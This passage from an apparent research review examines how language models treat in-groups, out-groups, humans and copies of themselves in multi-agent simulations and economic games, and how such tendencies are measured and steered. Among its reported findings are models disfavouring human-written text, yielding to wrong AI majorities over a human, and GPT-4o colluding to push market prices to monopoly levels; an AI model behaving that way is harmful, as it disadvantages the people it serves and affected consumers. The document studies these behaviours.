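Lee's simulations show the effects modest group differences can have over a longer period. Twenty agents, half labelled Kappa and half Tilon, took turns choosing how to treat a randomly selected partner. They could compliment, cooperate, offer an alliance, stay neutral, gossip or criticise. Each agent had a trust score for every other agent, which started at 0.5 and rose or fell by fixed amounts after each action. The agents could see their scores when choosing.

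In one run, a Qwen3 agent from the Kappa group met a Tilon agent and then a Kappa agent in consecutive turns, with a trust score of 0.50 towards each. It greeted the Tilon agent neutrally and complimented the Kappa agent. Across the runs with visible labels, all six models also treated their own group better. After 500 turns, average trust in the in-group exceeded trust in the out-group by between 0.014 (OLMo) and 0.100 (Qwen3). With the labels hidden, the gap was close to zero for every model.

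For Falcon, the model for which Lee gives a breakdown, group labels mainly lowered trust in the out-group. Average trust was 0.671 without labels, 0.670 toward the in-group and 0.624 toward the out-group.

The bias became visible only when Lee sorted the actions by recipient. LLaMA's agents paid compliments on about 85% of turns, and making the labels visible changed the frequency of each action by at most 0.6 percentage points. No model criticised or gossiped more when it could see the labels. But LLaMA's compliment rate was 11.9 points higher towards the in-group, at roughly 91% against 79%.

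Much of the growth in the trust gap comes from the simulation's rules. A compliment raises the giver's and the recipient's trust in each other by 0.15, while a neutral greeting changes nothing. The final gap is a running total of these changes, so it would grow even if the agents' behaviour stayed the same. Lee attributes about half of the accumulation to the rule that raises the recipient's trust.

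With 500 turns and 380 ordered pairs of agents, one agent acts towards any particular other about 1.3 times. Actions in both directions count, so each trust score has about 2.6 chances to change. If compliments are 10 percentage points more common within groups, the gap should accumulate to about 2.6 × 0.15 × 0.10, or 0.04. Lee's calibration, which used simulated agents without a language model, gives 0.119 for the same 10-point difference, three times as much.

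The simple estimate fits the main results better. For LLaMA's 11.9-point difference, it predicts a gap of 0.047 and Lee's calibration predicts 0.143, while the actual gap was 0.033. The calibration looks more accurate in the paper because it combines the actual gap with a smaller difference in compliments, 5.3 points, from a separate condition in which cooperation was rationed. The trust scores are therefore a poor guide to how fast inequality would grow elsewhere, and the difference in compliments measures the models' behavior more directly.

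These results don't show that the agents learned their bias from experience. The Qwen3 agent trusted both partners equally, so the label alone could explain its choice. Complimenting a partner also required no sacrifice, and a label tends to matter more in that case. When Lee limited how often agents could cooperate or offer alliances, the trust gap shrank for all six models. But the simulation also turned excess attempts into neutral greetings, which would shrink the gap by itself.

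Sorting each agent's actions by recipient may still not reveal what a whole population will do. In *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems*, Caticha, Sant'Ana and colleagues (2026) simulated 100 simple learning agents that exchanged opinions and came to trust those who agreed with them. Even without group bias, the agents split into two hostile camps unrelated to their labels. The researchers then made some agents overestimate their agreement with their own group and underestimate their agreement with the other.

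Once enough agents had this bias, trust followed the labels. Whether opinions also divided by label depended on the strength of the bias and how many agents had it. Someone auditing individual agents could measure the strength of the bias but could not predict which outcome would follow. This result is theoretical. Caticha and colleagues checked that a language model changes its opinions and trust roughly as their equations predict, but they have not yet looked for the same outcomes in a population of language models.

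### Group bias learned from experience

A model can also develop a bias between groups when it belongs to none of them. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, had models act as hiring consultants in a fictional city. In each of 40 rounds, the model filled a job by choosing among four applicants, one from each of the invented Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki groups. It then learned whether the hire had succeeded. Every applicant had a 90% chance of success in every job, but the model didn't know this.

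The researchers sorted the jobs into four types, represented by doctors, lawyers, childcare aides and janitors, and measured how far each group became concentrated in particular types:

stratification = 2 − average entropy of the groups' job distributions

The score runs from 0, when a group's jobs are spread evenly over the four types (an entropy of 2), to 2 for complete segregation, when they are all of one type (an entropy of 0). Random hiring scored 0.25, because 40 hires are too few to come out perfectly even. People scored 0.84, the most advanced models tested averaged 1.39, and OpenAI's o3 reached 1.83. Within each model family, newer and larger models segregated the groups more than their predecessors.

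*Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result From Locally Adaptive Exploration* (Bai, Fiske and Griffiths, 2022) had proposed an explanation for similar behaviour in people. If the first Tufa doctor does well, hiring another is sensible, but the employer then never finds out that a Weki doctor would have done equally well. The models' results fit this account. Cutting the success rate to 10%, so that early hires usually failed, led the models to try more groups and generally reduced segregation.

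In most cases, the jobs each group ended up in changed between runs, so the pattern came from chance events in the game and not from associations with the invented names. Claude Sonnet 4 is a partial exception. When it answered without reasoning first, it had one of the highest segregation scores and its assignments were much more consistent between runs, which suggests that the names or the order of the applicants had some influence.

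Because all applicants were equally good, a model told only to maximise successful hires could segregate them without reducing the expected number of successes. But in a version where the groups did differ, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash identified the best group for a type of job only 26% of the time, about the same as guessing. Doubling the number of rounds didn't help. The most effective remedy Wu and colleagues found was adding diversity to the stated goal, which reduced segregation in most models to below the level expected from random hiring.

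Information about individuals helped too, as it did when Chen's stronger models rewarded a generous outsider. In a version of the task about resettling refugees, giving each person's age and education lowered the segregation score by 0.70 on average. Hair colour and tattoo shape lowered it by 0.42, even though neither helps much in predicting where a refugee will do well.

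## When the groups are humans and AI systems

The labels "human" and "AI" give a model more information about a counterpart than "Blue" and "Gold" do. Developers train models to be helpful and considerate to people, so a model may treat a human counterpart well, even one from the other group. Developers have published much less about how a model should treat another AI. According to *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026), the guidelines from OpenAI and Anthropic mainly cover which agents' instructions a model should follow.

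The model may also be paired with a copy of itself. A copy is likely to make the same choice, so a model that cooperates with one could be acting out of self-interest rather than loyalty.

### Offers to people and to AI systems

In their University of Chicago working paper from February 2026, Araujo and Uhlig had six models play the ultimatum game for $10, $100, $1,000 and $10,000. Each model played both roles, sometimes for itself and sometimes as an adviser to a person, against either a human or another AI. The researchers collected 50 answers for each combination.

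This table shows the average share each model offered as proposer. The last two columns show how many percentage points more it offered to a human than to an AI, calculated from the paper's regression:

| Model | Average offer | Extra for a human, playing for itself | Extra for a human, advising a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | +10.7 | +2.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% | −7.5 | −39.7 |
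| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 33.1% | +20.0 | +36.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% | −21.7 | +14.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | +15.0 | +0.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% | +32.5 | +1.4 |

When the results from playing for themselves and advising a person were combined, four of the six models offered humans more than AI systems, Gemma offered humans less, and Llama 3.3 70B showed no significant difference. But for GPT-5 mini, Mistral and Llama 3.2 3B, most of the extra generosity toward humans disappeared when the model was advising a person. One possible reason is that the prompt used "a person" for a human responder when the model played for itself, but only "someone else" when it was an adviser.

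People usually offer 40% to 50% in this game, so the averages above half are unusual. In one setting, Llama 3.3 70B played for itself and offered another AI almost the whole sum. When it advised a person, it recommended offering about a fifth of $10, and a smaller share at higher stakes. Araujo and Uhlig suspect that training models to be polite causes the very high offers.

The models' written reasons suggest a different motive, since many describe rejection as the main risk. In one case, Mistral advised a person to keep $1 and give an AI $9 so that the AI would accept. A model could also offer humans more because it has learned that people reject low offers. A dictator game would remove this motive because the recipient cannot reject the offer.

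The same problem affects the paper's finding that proposers give up more of their potential payoff when the responder is human. Araujo and Uhlig measured this as follows:

forgone share = (best possible payoff − expected payoff) / best possible payoff

The best possible payoff is what remains after the smallest offer the responder would accept. For human responders, the researchers assumed a minimum of 25%. For AI responders, they used the average minimum that the same model stated when it played responder.

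Suppose a model is dividing $100 with a human. The most it can keep is $75, so an even split gives up a third of that. An offer of $10 gives up all of it, because the human is assumed to refuse. The measure counts both generous and stingy offers as losses.

When GPT-5 mini played for itself, it gave up 8% against an AI and 60% against a human. Its offers to humans averaged only about 18%, so most of that loss must come from offers below the assumed minimum. As an adviser, Gemma gave up 100% against humans because it recommended offering them almost nothing. Models playing for themselves gave up clearly more against humans in four of the five available comparisons. Models advising people gave up more against humans in three comparisons and less in two.

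As responders, the models didn't consistently favour humans either. When playing for itself, Llama 3.2 3B demanded about 43 percentage points more from a human proposer than from an AI, while Llama 3.3 70B demanded 25 points less.

### A norm that depends on belief

An allocation in which the allocator gives up nothing avoids the problem of rejection. Wang, Gu and colleagues had 64 agents, all running on OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, divide points between two recipients using the 13-column matrices described earlier. In one condition, both groups consisted of agents. In the second, the researchers told the agents that everyone in the other group was human.

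When both groups were agents, they favoured their own group in all three types of matrix. In the matrix where giving one recipient an extra point usually means giving the other one point less, the average choice was column 4.17, close to 15 points for the in-group recipient and 9 for the other. When the other group was human, the average was column 6.72, close to the even split of 12 each. The favouritism also disappeared in the other two matrices.

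The difference also grew over time. The agents wrote a short reflection after each decision and kept it in memory. Their choices became more partial during the all-agent runs but moved closer to the middle when the other group was human.

To explain these results, Wang, Gu and colleagues suggest that gpt-4o-mini absorbed a general tendency to favour its own group from human writing, and also learned a norm of treating people fairly. On this account, the norm suppresses the tendency only while the agent believes its counterpart is human. When the researchers made the agents doubt this, the bias against the supposed humans returned.

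That result supports the idea that belief matters, but it is less clear that the agents saw themselves as AI systems facing humans. Each agent's profile described a middle-school student with a name, an age and interests, and didn't mention AI. An agent playing a schoolchild might not see humans as different from itself. The experiment also didn't test a different outside group, such as teachers. If favouritism disappeared there too, a special norm towards humans wouldn't be needed to explain the change.

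Even if the explanation is right, the agents treated humans equally but did not favour them. The result also comes from one older model, in a task where the agents' choices lost them no points, which is the setting where Chen found the largest label effects. It doesn't show whether the agents would still follow the norm if treating humans fairly meant losing points.

### Whose answers models adopt

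Two studies from September 2026 tested how identity labels affect agreement and cooperation among agents. Neither had a model divide anything, and a model can rate AI systems' answers as better without giving those systems more money.

Soffer and colleagues tested 12 open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, which range from 3 to 72 billion parameters. Each model first answered a multiple-choice question alone. If it was right, it saw the question again with answers from seven supposed participants, who all gave the same wrong answer. The researchers varied the labels on those participants and counted how often the model switched to their answer:

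| Division | Wrong majority from the model's group | Wrong majority from the other group |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | 13.3% | 13.3% |
| AI and human | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| Own model family and GPT | 16.4% | 6.9% |
| Blue and green | 16.4% | 4.2% |

AI majorities persuaded the models more often than unlabelled majorities did. Human majorities had about as much influence as unlabelled ones, while the other two out-groups had significantly less. Soffer and colleagues suggest that training models to defer to people may protect human answers from this loss of influence. They also point out that the models may have assumed the unlabelled participants were human, in which case adding the human label would change little.

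The paper emphasises that the AI label increased agreement with the in-group the most. But the gap between in-group and out-group was smallest when the groups were humans and AI systems, at 5.6 points, compared with 9.5 for model families and 12.2 for the meaningless colour groups.

In another version of the experiment, one of the seven participants gave the right answer. When that participant was human and the other six were AI systems, the model sided with the wrong majority more often than when no human was present. This suggests that if a model weighs the votes of a group of AI reviewers, adding a human reviewer could make it more likely to side with the AI reviewers when they are wrong.

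Asking the models to reason before answering cut agreement with unlabelled majorities from 13.3% to 6.7% and removed most of the effects of identity. The findings therefore apply mainly to models that answer immediately. The study also did not include the leading commercial models.

### Cooperation between model families

*Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* put 9 to 25 agents from up to five model families into groups with a shared goal. In one game, they had to agree on a leader, who needed at least 75% of the votes. In another, they had to agree on whom to remove, one agent at a time. In every round, each agent chose two others to message. No agent gained anything by supporting its own model family.

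When agents could see one another's families, they formed clusters along family lines, agreeing more with agents that shared their label. Without labels, the clusters were almost unrelated to family. On average, labelled groups needed 30% more rounds and generated 55% more text, and their success rate fell from 96% to 81%.

The researchers then shuffled the labels, telling a Qwen model, for example, that it was a Gemma model. The clusters mostly followed the false labels. Colour labels had the same effect, so the agents were not simply recognising the writing style of models from their own family or relying on a particular family's reputation.

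The agents may have used the family labels to coordinate, without wanting their own family to win. The candidates for leader were otherwise hard to tell apart, so a shared label was an obvious basis for choosing the same one. With several families in the group, each label pointed to different candidates, which would make agreement harder even if no agent cared about its family. However, clusters also formed when the group had to answer difficult science questions, and labelled groups gave the right answer about 10% less often than unlabelled ones.

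### Playing against a copy

Belonging to the same model family is a weaker connection than being the same model. *The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025) tested pairs of models in a 20-round public goods game. Each model received 10 points per round and chose how many to contribute. The prompt described the opponent either as "another AI agent" or by the model's own name, although the opponent was a different model.

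The table shows how much the model's own name changed average contributions, in points per round, when both players had the same instruction:

| Model | Prioritise collective welfare | No stated priority | Prioritise own payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.3 | +0.5 | +3.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.4 | +0.5 | +3.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.1 | +0.2 | +2.0 |
| Qwen3 | −2.8 | +0.1 | +2.6 |

The name made models more cooperative when they were told to act selfishly and less cooperative when they were told to act collectively. The largest change across all pairings of instructions was about 4 points. When the instructions stated no priority, the change was half a point or less, which gives little sign of a built-in preference for copies.

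Long and Teplica then reworded the prompt, stopped reminding the models who their opponent was, and stopped asking for reasons. In this version, no average change exceeded 1.3 points, and several reversed direction. In a third experiment, four real copies of Claude Sonnet 4 played together with the collective instruction, and naming the opponents raised contributions by up to 2.5 points.

Some of this inconsistency may arise because a model doesn't recognise its own name. The prompt named the opponent but didn't tell the model which model it was. In one game, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote that playing with "Claude Sonnet 4" suggested it was facing "another AI". *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports similar confusion. When asked which version of Claude they were, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash both answered Claude 2.0. Telling models their true identity brought back a strong tendency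 to associate their own names with positive things. That experiment measured associations, so it doesn't show that the models would give their copies more money.

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, avoided the question of names by telling nine models how similar the other player's decisions were to their own, from 0% to 100%. The models then played a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. When similarity wasn't mentioned, all but GPT-4o defected almost every time. As the stated similarity rose from 0% to 100%, six models went from always defecting to always cooperating, and they began to cooperate fully somewhere between 60% and 80%.

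Self-interest alone can produce this switch. Suppose each player earns 8 points if both cooperate and 5 if both defect, and a player who cooperates while the other defects earns nothing. The model assigns probability *b* to the other player copying its choice, and the remaining probability to the other player defecting regardless. Defecting then earns 5 points for certain, and cooperating earns 8*b* on average, so cooperating is better when *b* exceeds 5/8, or 62.5%.

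This argument is controversial because the model's choice doesn't cause the other player's choice. Someone who counts only the consequences they cause should defect even against an exact copy. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level of similarity, and in its reasoning it tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker. Claude Haiku 4.5 behaved more strangely, cooperating 70% of the time at a similarity score of 80% but never at higher scores.

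The models' written reasoning was mostly about their own payoffs and rarely about the players' joint welfare. That makes favouritism an unlikely explanation for the cooperation, though stated reasons are weak evidence. Kundu and colleagues also found that Gemini and Claude responded to similarity scores that were random noise, so a model can cooperate with a supposedly similar player without good evidence that the two are similar.

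### Preference for AI-written text

A model can also treat people differently without any label. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) asked five models to choose between two descriptions of the same product, scientific paper or film, one written by a person and the other by a model. The researchers showed every pair in both orders because some models tend to pick whichever comes first.

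Human judges made the same choices without knowing who had written the descriptions. If the AI-written text was simply better, they should have preferred it about as often as the models did. These are the results for descriptions written by GPT-4:

| Item | Models chose the AI-written version | People chose the AI-written version |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 89% | 36% |
| Papers | 78% | 61% |
| Films | 70% | 58% |

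When GPT-3.5 wrote the descriptions, the difference was still large for products (66% against 29%) but disappeared for films. The human figures are rough because only six people judged each type of item. The models are also several generations old.

Laurito and colleagues call this a bias against humans, but a preference for a certain style would produce the same choices. They also suggest that human writing may contain signs of the writer's class, gender or nationality, which could trigger more familiar biases. A seller who writes their own advertisement could lose a sale under any of these explanations.

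Models don't seem to prefer their own writing to other AI-written text. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed the data to see whether models chose their own descriptions more often than expected, given each writer's popularity and each judge's general preference for AI-written text. The difference was 1.9 percentage points, which is not statistically significant. The analysis would probably have detected a difference of 3.4 points or more, but could easily have missed a smaller one. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 showed no extra preference for each other's text either.

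### Where the findings conflict

Most of the evidence that models favour their own family comes from experiments that state identities outright. Żatuchin found no clear own-model preference when models saw only the text, and the clusters in the cooperation games matched false labels more closely than true families. How a model treats others in its family therefore seems to depend more on what the prompt says about them than on whether it recognises them.

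The findings about humans and AI systems are harder to reconcile. A human label removed favouritism in the costless task and raised offers in most of the ultimatum-game models, yet models agreed more with AI majorities and preferred AI-written descriptions. These results can all be true, because thinking that someone deserves a fair share is different from trusting their answer or liking their prose. But none of them shows that a model weighs a human's payoff differently from an AI's.

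In many real decisions, a model may be influenced by both the author's label and the writing. For example, a grant applicant may be identified as human, which could help them, but submit an application in their own words, which could count against them. Laurito and colleagues varied the writing and left the author unlabelled. The allocation experiments varied the label but gave the model no writing to judge. An experiment could test which matters more by having a model divide a budget between applicants, with the label and the writing varied separately.

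## What produces the sensitivity and what changes it

There are four main explanations for why language models respond to a counterpart's conduct and group. More than one can be true, but they make different predictions:

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Models learned human habits from their training text | Human-like responses even in unfamiliar situations, which change if the text changes |
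| Models recall published experiments | Responses that shrink when the prompt disguises the experiment |
| Developers trained models to be fair and helpful | Even splits and little group bias, whatever the group label |
| Models conform to the conduct shown in the prompt | Responses that follow the pattern in the prompt, even an unusual one |

The text that models learn from does contain group bias. In an earlier version of their study, which covered 56 models, Hu and colleagues examined four large collections of web text that developers commonly use for training. Sentences beginning with "We are" had 68% higher odds of being positive than sentences beginning with "They are", which had 69% higher odds of being negative. In 44 of the 56 models, the positive bias towards "we" was statistically indistinguishable from the bias in the human text, as the first explanation predicts.

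Later training seems to remove part of this bias. Hu and colleagues found that models trained to follow instructions were less negative about "them" than models of the same size without that training, but no less positive about "us". The third explanation also fits Claude Opus 5.5, which barely copied favouritism from its log. Chen suggests that a model can have a built-in tendency against favouring its own side.

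Helpfulness might explain why a model gives more after a kind act than after an unkind one. A general preference for fairness doesn't explain that difference. *What Do LLMs Want?*, a Federal Reserve working paper by Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), points out that developers train models to satisfy users, so a model may give up a higher payoff for an answer that seems more pleasing. A user who mentions that a colleague spoke badly of them probably wants the model to take that into account, and the model may give the colleague less for that reason. The reciprocity experiments don't separate this effort to please the user from a tendency to repay good and bad treatment.

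Conformity explains the history effect well, because favouritism reversed when Chen reversed the behaviour shown in the log. It can't explain the label effect, because a prompt with no history contains no behaviour to copy.

### Recall and data leakage

Barrie and Törnberg (2025) argue that when groups of models behave like people, researchers can't tell whether the behaviour emerged from the models' interaction, as they often assume, or from data leakage. Data leakage occurs when a model's training text already contains the experiment and its result. A model trained on descriptions of Tajfel's group experiments could reproduce his findings without having any tendency to favour a group. Both explanations predict the same choices, so repeating the classic experiment can't distinguish them.

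In response to the claim that models only repeat Tajfel's famous result, Chen argues that a model doing so would not have reversed its favouritism to match her scripted logs. This is a good answer, but models may have learned conformity itself from the many accounts in training text of people going along with their group. Chen's test shows that the models adapt to new evidence in the prompt, but it doesn't show where they learned to do so.

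The reply also covers only group favouritism. An equivalent test for reciprocity would use a log in which everyone answers favours with harm and measure whether the model does the same.

The Federal Reserve paper contains more direct signs of recall. Cook and colleagues tested ten open-weight models on a dictator game in which player B could turn down player A's offer, but A would then keep the whole pot. A therefore had no reason to fear rejection. Most of the models still offered close to half, at least under some wordings. The explanation from Microsoft's Phi 4 for an offer of 40% was that "offers around 40-50% are commonly accepted". Google's Gemma 3 offered nothing or almost nothing, and its explanation described this as a gamble that the other player would accept.

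Both explanations apply to the ultimatum game, in which a proposer risks rejection. The two models seem to have recognised the general type of game but used arguments from the wrong version.

Cook and colleagues also disguised the game. In one version, a currency trader can offer a buyer a discount, and if the buyer refuses, the trader sells at the full price. The payoffs are structured as in the original game, so the most profitable discount is zero. Offers generally moved towards zero as the disguises became more abstract and anonymous, and both Llama 4 models offered nothing in the currency versions. Cook and colleagues conclude from the models' written reasoning that the disguise works at least partly by drawing the models away from the academic literature.

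But the disguise also removed the social setting. Few people would expect a trader to give a buyer half the value of a position, so the disguise would eliminate the effect of a sharing norm learned from ordinary text as well as any recall of the experiments. A better test of recall would keep two people sharing a windfall but describe the situation in a way no published study has.

### What the written reasons reveal

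Leng and Yuan found that most models were 16 to 42 percentage points more likely to choose generously when they mentioned repaying kindness, and 9 to 28 points less likely when they mentioned self-interest. They argue that both links are causal. They compared runs of the same prompt, so differences between prompts can't explain the links, and the remaining variation comes from the randomness with which a model picks each word.

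The argument is partly right. If the prompt and the model are identical, two runs can diverge only because the model happened to write different words, so something in those words led to the different choice. But that may not have been the reason Leng and Yuan coded. A run might begin "I will choose B2" and then add that A had been kind, in which case the choice was already fixed when the model gave its reason.

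Suppose a model announces a generous choice at the start of 60 out of 100 runs and a selfish one in the other 40, and always does what it announced. It goes on to mention repaying kindness in 40 of the generous runs and 5 of the selfish ones. These figures are invented:

| | Generous choice | Selfish choice | Share generous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions repaying kindness | 40 | 5 | 89% |
| Doesn't mention it | 20 | 35 | 36% |

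The mention is associated with a 53-percentage-point difference, although deleting it would not change any choice. Leng and Yuan's regression would have the same problem, because it accounts for whether a value appears anywhere in the reasoning but not for the order.

Some of the coded reasons may also nearly restate the choice. The codebook's example of altruism is the statement that A will get more if the model chooses B1. A model about to choose B1 could easily produce that statement even if concern for A played no part in the choice.

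Leng and Yuan also trained a separate algorithm to predict each choice from the payoffs and the coded reasons. It predicted GPT-4's choices correctly 98% of the time in the basic dictator game and 78% of the time in the direct reciprocity game. They treat this accuracy as evidence that the written reasoning is relevant to the choice. But the payoffs alone might predict many of the choices, so a fair test would compare the algorithm's accuracy with and without the reasons.

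Researchers could test whether the reason a model gives affects its choice by editing that reason. They would stop the model just before its final answer, replace the sentence about repaying kindness with a neutral one, and let the model finish. If the choices changed, the sentence had an effect.

### Generosity inside the model

Two studies changed models' internal activity directly. Both began with pairs of prompts that differed in only a few words, such as "generous" in one and "selfish" in the other.

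Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, tested Llama 3.1 8B in a dictator game. The model gave away 49.1% of its money when the prompt included the word "generous", 22.1% when it included "selfish", and 46.4% when it included neither, so "selfish" changed the model's giving far more than "generous" did.

While a model processes a prompt, each of its layers holds a long list of numbers representing the text so far. Many ideas are mixed together in these numbers. Zhang and colleagues separated them with sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite the list as a combination of a few active "features", which often correspond to recognisable ideas. They then looked for the features behind the difference between the two prompts:

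δ = h(generous) − h(selfish)

score of feature i = δ · dᵢ

Here h is the list of numbers at one layer, δ is the difference between the two prompts, and dᵢ is the direction in which feature i changes the numbers. The dot product measures how much of the difference lies in that direction. To avoid features tied to one wording, the researchers repeated the calculation with eight other pairs of prompts and kept only features that scored highly, with the same sign, in all nine pairs. They selected the top 2,048, or 0.024% of all features.

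They next tested whether these features affected giving. Using a method called activation patching, they ran the generous prompt but replaced the values of selected features with those from the selfish prompt. They did this separately for features that were relatively more active in multi-step reasoning problems and for those more active in simpler judgments, such as whether a film review is positive. Replacing the reasoning-related features' values cut giving by 10.3 percentage points, nearly two fifths of the gap between the two prompts. Replacing those of the simpler-judgment features cut it by 1.0 point, and replacing those of a random selection of the remaining features cut it by 0.6.

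Finally, Zhang and colleagues combined the features from both groups into a single direction, f, and added it to the model's activity under a prompt that mentioned neither generosity nor selfishness:

h′ = h + αf

A positive α pushes the model towards generosity and a negative one towards selfishness. The direction came from the dictator game but also worked in other games. As the sender in a trust game, the model normally sent 16.4% of its money, compared with 43.2% when α was 1 and 2.8% when α was −1. The same change had almost no effect on the answers to three short numerical puzzles, so it did not simply make the model produce larger numbers.

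Cook and colleagues used a simpler method, known as control vectors. It doesn't break the activity down into features:

1. They wrote pairs of prompts for the currency version of the game, describing the model as "a rationally optimizing agent" in one and "a fair and equitable agent" in the other.
2. They recorded the model's internal activity for both prompts and subtracted one from the other, which gave a direction running from fairness to self-interest.
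3. They added a multiple of that direction at each step while the model played the game, and sampled about 100 answers at each strength.

The direction came from the currency game but shifted offers only slightly there. It shifted them considerably in the ordinary dictator game, towards zero at one end and an even split at the other. Gemma 3, which normally offered nothing, also moved towards an even split at extreme strengths.

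Because these directions carry over between games, they probably represent something more general than a memory of one experiment. But both studies found them by instructing a model to behave in a certain way, so the directions might represent the instruction. Even if adding a direction makes a model generous, that direction may not be what normally makes it generous.

Neither study tested reciprocity or group cues. The counterparts had no record of past conduct and no group labels, and the model moved first in the trust game, so it had no kindness to repay. Zhang and colleagues came closest with the ultimatum game, where the generous direction raised the smallest offer the model would accept as a responder. A purely generous responder would have no obvious reason to demand more. The result makes more sense if the direction represents a standard of fair shares, which a model can apply to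 what it gives and what it receives.

Researchers could use the same methods to study cues, by comparing prompts in which a counterpart had been kind or unkind and checking whether the resulting direction matches the one for generosity. If it does, an unkind act may simply make the model less generous. Otherwise, the model probably handles past conduct separately.

### Wording, personas and randomness

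Chen compared her original prompt with three rewordings: a plain-prose version, a compressed list of labels and values, and a version that said "team" instead of "group". The plain-prose version eliminated gpt-4.1-mini's history effect. Across the four wordings, the size of the history effect varied by 2 points or less on only 7 of the 15 OpenAI models.

This is some evidence against the conformity explanation, because a model that copies its group should do so whether the group is described in prose or in a list. Smaller models may find the pattern harder to extract from prose, which would be consistent with the effect persisting on the nine stronger models. The label effect in the costly task was steadier, with a median range of 1.2 points. In the costless task it varied by 3 to 5 points, and the word "team" alone raised it to the maximum of 10 on gpt-5.4 and gpt-5.6-terra.

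Changing the role described in the prompt can have an even larger effect on generosity. Cook and colleagues presented their dictator game in three ways: the model advised player A, played against the user ("me" and "you"), or took the part of player A in a story about two players. These are the approximate offers as a share of the pot, calculated from the paper's regressions:

| Model | Advising player A | Playing against the user | Taking the part of player A |
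|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1% | 16% | 44% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 6% | 29% | 51% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1% | 46% | 45% |
| OLMo 2 | 53% | 51% | 54% |

These differences also affect how well an experiment can measure responses to cues. A model that offers only 1% can barely lower its offer to punish an unkind act, so an experiment that cast Llama 4 Scout as an adviser could miss a tendency to punish that would be visible when it played for itself.

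Personas affect a model's decisions most when they describe how to decide. Cook and colleagues gave seven models 60 detailed personas with names, jobs and home towns. Differences between personas explained about two thirds of the variation in Gemma 3's offers but less than 6% in every other model. In one case, Mistral Small 3.1, playing an accountant, offered 45% and justified the offer in the language of an experienced professional.

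Leng and Yuan found a similar contrast when they built personas from the survey answers of Chen and Li's participants. Age, gender and history of charitable giving made little difference to the models' choices, but a stated strategy such as "try to choose equal payoff" shifted them toward that strategy. The personas that stopped gpt-oss-120B from responding to favours in Bose's experiment also described ways of dealing with others.

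Randomness in the model's output matters much less. Leng and Yuan raised the temperature from 0.2 to 0.8 and found no substantial change in group effects or reciprocity, apart from slightly weaker reciprocity in Mixtral. Chen tested five models at temperatures of 0 and 0.5, and the history effect remained larger than the label effect.

Asking a model to reason step by step does change the results, in different directions for different models. When Leng and Yuan told models to answer directly, the effects moved as follows:

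| Model | Favouring the in-group | Direct reciprocity | Indirect reciprocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Stronger | Weaker | Weaker |
| LLaMA 3 70B | Weaker | About the same | Stronger |
| Mixtral | Weaker | Stronger | Stronger |

The paper is inconsistent about how reasoning affects GPT-4's general generosity. The main text reports that reasoning makes GPT-4 more prosocial, while the appendix reports more self-interest and less concern for the total payoff. Still, writing out reasons affects the choice in some models, although the coding can't show which reasons have this effect.

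### Changing the training

Changing the training text is the most direct way to test whether it produces group bias. Hu and colleagues further trained models from three older families, GPT-2, BLOOM and BLOOMZ, on tweets by American Republicans and Democrats. Before this training, the odds of a positive sentence were 86% higher when it began with "We are" than with "They are", and the odds of a negative sentence were 82% higher when it began with "They are". Afterwards, these figures rose to 361% and 550%. Partisan text therefore increased both biases, especially hostility towards the other side.

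They then retrained the smallest GPT-2 model on filtered versions of the tweets. Removing half of the positive sentences about the in-group, half of the negative ones about the out-group, or half of both made little difference. Removing all the sentences of both kinds brought the biases back to about their original level or below, and the positive bias towards "we" almost disappeared.

This is good evidence that training text can cause group bias in what a model writes. The filtering's success is less surprising, because the researchers removed the kinds of sentence that their measure counts. They didn't ask the models to divide anything, so the effect on allocations is unknown.

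Other researchers have trained a model on choices instead of opinions. Chen, Hansen and Lu, in *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics*, summarise a 2025 experiment with GPT-4o. The researchers first had the model play trust games, ultimatum games and prisoner's dilemmas, and estimated how much it disliked inequality. Their measure builds on a standard formula:

utility = own payoff − envy × (amount behind) − guilt × (amount ahead)

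GPT-4o's envy weight was 0.18, close to the human 0.16, but its guilt weight was 0.67, almost three times the human 0.24. In a dictator game, giving away a dollar costs the giver a dollar but reduces their lead over the recipient by two. At GPT-4o's guilt weight, that reduces guilt by the equivalent of $1.34, so giving is worthwhile until the split is even. At the human weight, it reduces guilt by only $0.48, so this formula predicts that the giver would keep everything.

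GPT-4o's choices also barely changed with the payoffs, which fits the idea that its training favours fair-looking answers. Telling it to be purely self-interested changed its average behaviour only modestly and did not make it more responsive to the payoffs.

The researchers then used formulas to generate a few hundred training examples. Each example described the payoffs, gave the action its formula recommended and explained the reasoning. One set came from a purely selfish formula, and the other from a formula that also rewards a "Kantian" choice, meaning one that would turn out well if everyone in the same position made it.

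After training, the model's estimated preferences moved towards the formula used to generate its examples, and its choices became more consistent with its stated beliefs about the other player. The change also affected tasks outside the training games. In a simulated market, the original GPT-4o cooperated with a rival seller when told not to undermine profits, and prices rose to the monopoly level or higher. The Kantian version resisted stable collusion. It also did better on a test of social bias, answering 97% of one set of questions correctly, up from 72%.

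These results show that a small amount of training can change how a model weighs its own payoff against another's, but not that it can change how the model responds to being helped or harmed. Chen and colleagues list reciprocity among the formulas that could generate training examples, but the experiment used only the selfish and Kantian formulas.

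## What the sensitivity means when a model decides for someone else

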